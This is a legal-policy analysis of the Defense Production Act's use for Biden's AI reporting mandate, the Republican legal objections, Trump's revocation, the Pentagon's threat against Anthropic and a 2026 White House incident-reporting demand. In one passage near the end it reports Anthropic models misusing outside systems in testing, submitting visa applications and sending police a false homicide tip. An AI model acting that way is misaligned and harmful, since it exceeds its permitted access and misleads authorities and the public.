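*United States v. Morton Salt*, which the Supreme Court decided in February 1950, seven months before Congress passed the Act, is a more useful guide than the steel seizure case of 1952. The steel case is the best-known Korean War case about presidential power over industry, but its outcome did not depend on Section 705. In *Morton Salt*, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to stop certain trade practices. After they filed their first compliance reports, it demanded more detailed ones. The producers objected, partly because the Commission had not used its reporting power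 in this way before.

The Court ruled for the Commission, holding that a demand for information is valid if it is within the agency's authority, is not too indefinite and seeks reasonably relevant information. It also said that long disuse may be a reason to look closely at whether a power exists, but that an agency does not lose a power Congress granted by leaving it unused. The case concerned a different statute and companies already under an order, so it would not have decided a challenge to the AI mandate. But its reasoning would have made it hard for a company to win merely by showing that BIS had never demanded red-team results before.

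The Court added that an agency cannot gain a power by using it unchallenged, so BIS could not have won just by citing decades of surveys that companies had answered without complaint.

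## How the objection travelled from Congress to the campaign and the revocation

Donald Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order at a campaign event in Iowa on 2 December 2023. Over the next two weeks, prominent Republicans in Congress began to object to the order's use of the Defense Production Act. Their argument became more detailed and gained supporters until March 2024, but it hardly appears in the documents Trump used to campaign against the order and then revoke it.

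### From concern to a charge of illegality

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told reporters in early December 2023 that members of his party were concerned about the use of the Act. According to Axios, he did not doubt Biden's intentions but wanted to deal with AI through legislation. On 13 December, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told administration officials at a hearing that Biden was inconsistent for using the Act on AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production. She also said the broad scope of the order "moves us into a permission based approval process".

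Saif Khan, a senior adviser at the Commerce Department, replied that the mandate was "really just an information gathering exercise". He was right that the reporting paragraph required no approvals, and his answer pointed to the clause that BIS cited nine months later. The complaint about semiconductors was more about Biden's priorities than his powers, since neglecting one use of a statute does not prevent a president from using it in other ways.

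Industry had joined the opposition by January. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order*, which carries the opening of a Politico report, describes the tech lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists as trying to cripple the order days before its first major deadlines. Rounds, blunter by then, told Politico that there was "not a national emergency" on AI. The campaign did not stop the first round of reporting. BIS sent out its survey on 26 January, and three days later *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that companies would begin to disclose their test results.

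Twenty Republican state attorneys general wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in February, in response to a Commerce request for information about AI. Their letter became the critics' main legal text. They argued that the Act did not authorize the mandate and warned against using regulation to introduce political bias by stifling what the administration saw as "disinformation", according to the Utah Attorney General. Of these two complaints, only the one about censorship became a campaign theme.

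### The hearings of March 2024

A House Financial Services subcommittee held the first of the two March hearings on the 12th, to prepare for renewing the Act. *Mission Critical* (House Financial Services Committee, 2024) records that the subcommittee's chairman, Blaine Luetkemeyer of Missouri, reviewed recent uses of the Act and singled out the AI reporting mandate as the more controversial of Biden's two latest uses. Most of the discussion was about munitions, shipbuilding and Chinese control of critical minerals.

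Representative Young Kim, a California Republican, asked whether any president had used the Act this way before. Luke Nicastro of the Congressional Research Service answered that the Commerce Department had long used Title VII for its industrial base assessments, but to his knowledge never for one on AI. He seems to have been unaware of the 1994 assessment that LawAI later identified, but his account was otherwise substantially correct. Congress heard it nine days before two witnesses at the other hearing said they knew of no earlier use of the Act to extract information.

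Jeffrey Nadaner, a former Defense Department official, had a different criticism. He told the House Financial Services Committee that surveys were "a very old way of doing things", because commercial software could now show a supply chain's capabilities almost instantly. Software may be able to do that for parts and suppliers, but it would not have given the government a developer's unpublished red-team results.

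Luetkemeyer also entered into the record a letter from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which had recently started a campaign against presidents' use of emergency powers. Americans for Prosperity (2024) then publicized Kim's exchange with Nicastro as a key moment of the hearing.

The second hearing, on 21 March, was about Biden's order itself. Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired the House Oversight Committee's technology subcommittee, said that the use of the Act "appears to be executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal". She and one of her witnesses, Adam Thierer, both cited the state attorneys general. The Washington Times (2024) reported her charge the same day.

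The Democrats and their witness, Nicol Turner Lee, replied mainly that Congress had failed to act. Connolly told the House Oversight Committee that the current Congress had passed 31 laws, half of them naming post offices, and that none of the pending AI bills was likely to pass. He also read out praise for the order from witnesses whom Republicans had called to an earlier hearing. Timmons agreed that Congress needed to act but said its slowness did not entitle the president to legislate. He was assuming that no statute authorized Biden's action. Connolly and Turner Lee could have cited Section 705 in response, but they focused on congressional inaction, which made the mandate look less lawful than it was.

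The hearing also showed that the participants knew little about what Commerce was doing. Chilson did not know how companies were supposed to report. He said he had heard that Commerce asked some companies for information in mid-December, about six weeks before the BIS survey. Either he had the date wrong or Commerce had made an earlier, less formal request.

### Claims about the mandate

Several of the strongest statements at the 21 March hearing do not match the order or the rule that BIS later proposed. Neither text supports Mace's claim about daily reports, and she used the order's phrase "on an ongoing basis" a few minutes after making it.

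Mace also told the House Oversight Committee that developers had to notify the government "if they are even considering developing new AI systems". This was partly right. The order covered companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model, and the proposed rule covered activity planned for the next six months, so a company could have to report before it trained anything. But the duty applied only to very large models, and a company that is only considering a model has not demonstrated an intent to develop it. Her script, published in the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024), used the phrase "powerful new AI systems", but she left out "powerful" when she spoke, which made the claim much broader. Chilson later said, more accurately, that companies had to report if they were thinking of crossing the threshold.

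Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute said that developers of high-risk AI would have to "submit to government-run red teaming", but Section 4.2 required companies only to report the results of their own tests. Later in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing under voluntary agreements.

Mace's remark that the new powers had "no logical sunset" is the easiest of these claims to defend. Biden set no end date, and BIS did not propose one. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025, as the other subcommittee had just discussed, but that was a weak safeguard. Roger Zakheim of the Ronald Reagan Institute, one of that subcommittee's witnesses, counted the coming renewal as the 54th, and Section 705 stays in force for two years after the Act expires. A new president's power to cancel the mandate without Congress was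 the more practical limit, and Trump used it ten months after the hearing.

Mace also asked whether developers should have to hand over all their test results, "even those concerning politics or religion". Neither politics nor religion was among the four subjects on the order's interim list. Her worry about data security was better founded. She quoted John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who had warned that the reports could give a foreign adversary a "target list" of American AI computing sites. Companies did have to report where their large clusters were, so anyone who stole Commerce's files could have obtained such a list.

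### The pledge, the platform and the revocation

In Iowa, Trump promised to "cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order" and, in the same sentence, to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" on his first day back in office. He did not mention the Defense Production Act in the pledge. It came eleven days before McMorris Rodgers's hearing and more than two months before the attorneys general's letter, so neither could have prompted it.

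The Republican Party did not use the legal argument in its July 2024 platform, although the whole argument was available by then. The party promised to repeal a "dangerous" order that "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". In its place it offered AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". These objections were to Biden's AI policy, and would have applied equally to an act of Congress with the same content.

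Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda and gave no separate reason for revoking the AI order. In the opening section, Trump accused the previous administration of unpopular, inflationary, "illegal" and radical practices, but he was referring to the entire list, which included orders on immigration and climate, and he made no finding about Section 705.

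Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which set out his own AI policy. He described Biden's policies as barriers to innovation and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He also told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. In its fact sheet, the White House complained of "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". Neither document included the argument that Biden had exceeded his powers under the Act.

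House Republicans gave similar reasons when they praised the new policy at a 2025 hearing. Representative Scott Fitzgerald of Wisconsin spoke about free speech and entrepreneurs and warned against officials who regulate what they do not understand, according to FedScoop's *House Republicans forecast 'light touch' regulatory approach to AI under Trump*.

Whether the legal objection influenced the revocation can therefore only be inferred. The fact sheet's complaint about government control probably referred in part to Section 4.2, since most of Biden's order gave work to federal agencies and the reporting mandate was its main direct demand on AI developers. Months of Republican attacks on the mandate may also have made the whole order easier to cancel. But a president worried only about the Act could have revoked only the reporting paragraphs. Trump also revoked the provisions on the government's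 AI workforce and contracting, which Mace had told the House Oversight Committee she welcomed.

No court appears to have decided the question before the revocation, which also removed the most likely occasion for a ruling. Courts usually wait for an agency to finish a rule before they review it, and BIS never finished this one. The companies that received the January 2024 survey could have challenged it, but they had little to gain from a public fight with the Commerce Department over one questionnaire. The attorneys general would have had to show that the mandate harmed their states, which is difficult when it applies to a handful of private firms.

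### Renewing the Act

The AI mandate was getting little attention by the time the House returned to the Act's renewal. At a hearing on 12 June 2025, recorded in the House Financial Services Committee's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (2025), Chairman Warren Davidson of Ohio said the previous administration had arguably misused the Act. He gave infant formula and residential heat pumps as examples and did not mention AI in his opening statement. One of the draft bills before his subcommittee would have required the president to declare a national emergency before using certain powers, as many critics of the mandate had seemed to want. But the draft applied only to Title I, so it would not have affected reports under Section 705.

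Congress has since mainly postponed the Act's expiry and is not known to have narrowed Section 705. The administration kept using the Act after the September 2026 deadline. On 8 October it announced up to $150 million in Title III money for refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Two weeks later, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described further funding for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. These announcements are consistent with a short extension to 11 December 2026 but do not prove one, because an agency can sometimes spend money that Congress provided earlier.

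### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The Trump administration threatened the AI company Anthropic with a much stronger part of the Act. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted terms that allowed any lawful use. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Amodei had repeatedly expressed ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI, according to *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026).

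Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, according to Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) called this "an enormous escalation" from Biden's reporting requirements. Section 705 requires a company to answer questions, but the company can still choose what it sells and to whom. Title I lets the president require a company to accept a contract and allocate its services on conditions he chooses.

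The legal strength of the threat depended on what Hegseth wanted. If he wanted the existing model without Anthropic's contractual restrictions, the government could argue that it was buying the same product on different terms and rely on the broad wording of the allocation power. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of the service, and that it did not sell Claude without them to anyone. If Hegseth wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude, the government's position was weaker. Commerce regulations normally let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, and Rozenshtein doubted that the Act clearly authorizes the government to compel a new product. Forced retraining would also have raised an unsettled free speech question, since a company's choices in training a model may count as expression.

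Rozenshtein pointed out the irony that Republicans had called Biden's far milder use of the Act overreach. The inconsistency is real for anyone who had argued that the Act was only for emergencies, but smaller for the attorneys general, who accepted that a president could order production for military defense. On their reading, a demand that Anthropic supply the armed forces is closer to the Act's purpose than a demand for test results. Biden's mandate also helped Hegseth somewhat by making it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act did not cover AI at all.

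Hegseth appears not to have carried out the threat. The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under other laws, and a federal appeals court upheld one of those designations in September 2026.

### The demand for incident reports

By October 2026, the Trump administration was itself asking AI companies for mandatory reports. On 29 September, the White House had announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president presented both as evidence that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

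Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused outside systems during testing. One had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, and another had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, a process it called "not optional".

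*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the task force's full statement, which mentions neither the Defense Production Act nor any other statute and sets no penalty for companies that do not report. The task force relied on a "critical national security obligation" and a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI developers, presumably the accord of 29 September. Such memorandums are often not legally binding, and even a binding one would not cover companies that had not signed it. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI firms.

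The demand was broader than Section 4.2 in two ways. It had no computing threshold, so it applied to small developers as well as large ones, and the task force wanted Anthropic to be transparent with the public as well as the government. But it was weaker in that companies had to report only when something went wrong, whereas Biden wanted training plans and test results in advance. Biden had also named a statute with criminal penalties.

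The task force began to work out the details in the middle of the month. It warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to design a process for reporting incidents. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training.

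If Michael wants a legal basis for the process, Section 705 is an obvious candidate. Like Biden's officials, he would have to explain which task under the Act the reports would help the government carry out. A report that a model had broken into a defense supplier's network would be easy to justify, but one about a false tip to the police would be much harder.

The Federal Trade Commission has its own power to compel documents, so it did not need the Act. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 15 October that the Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible harm to consumers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was also a co-chair of the task force.
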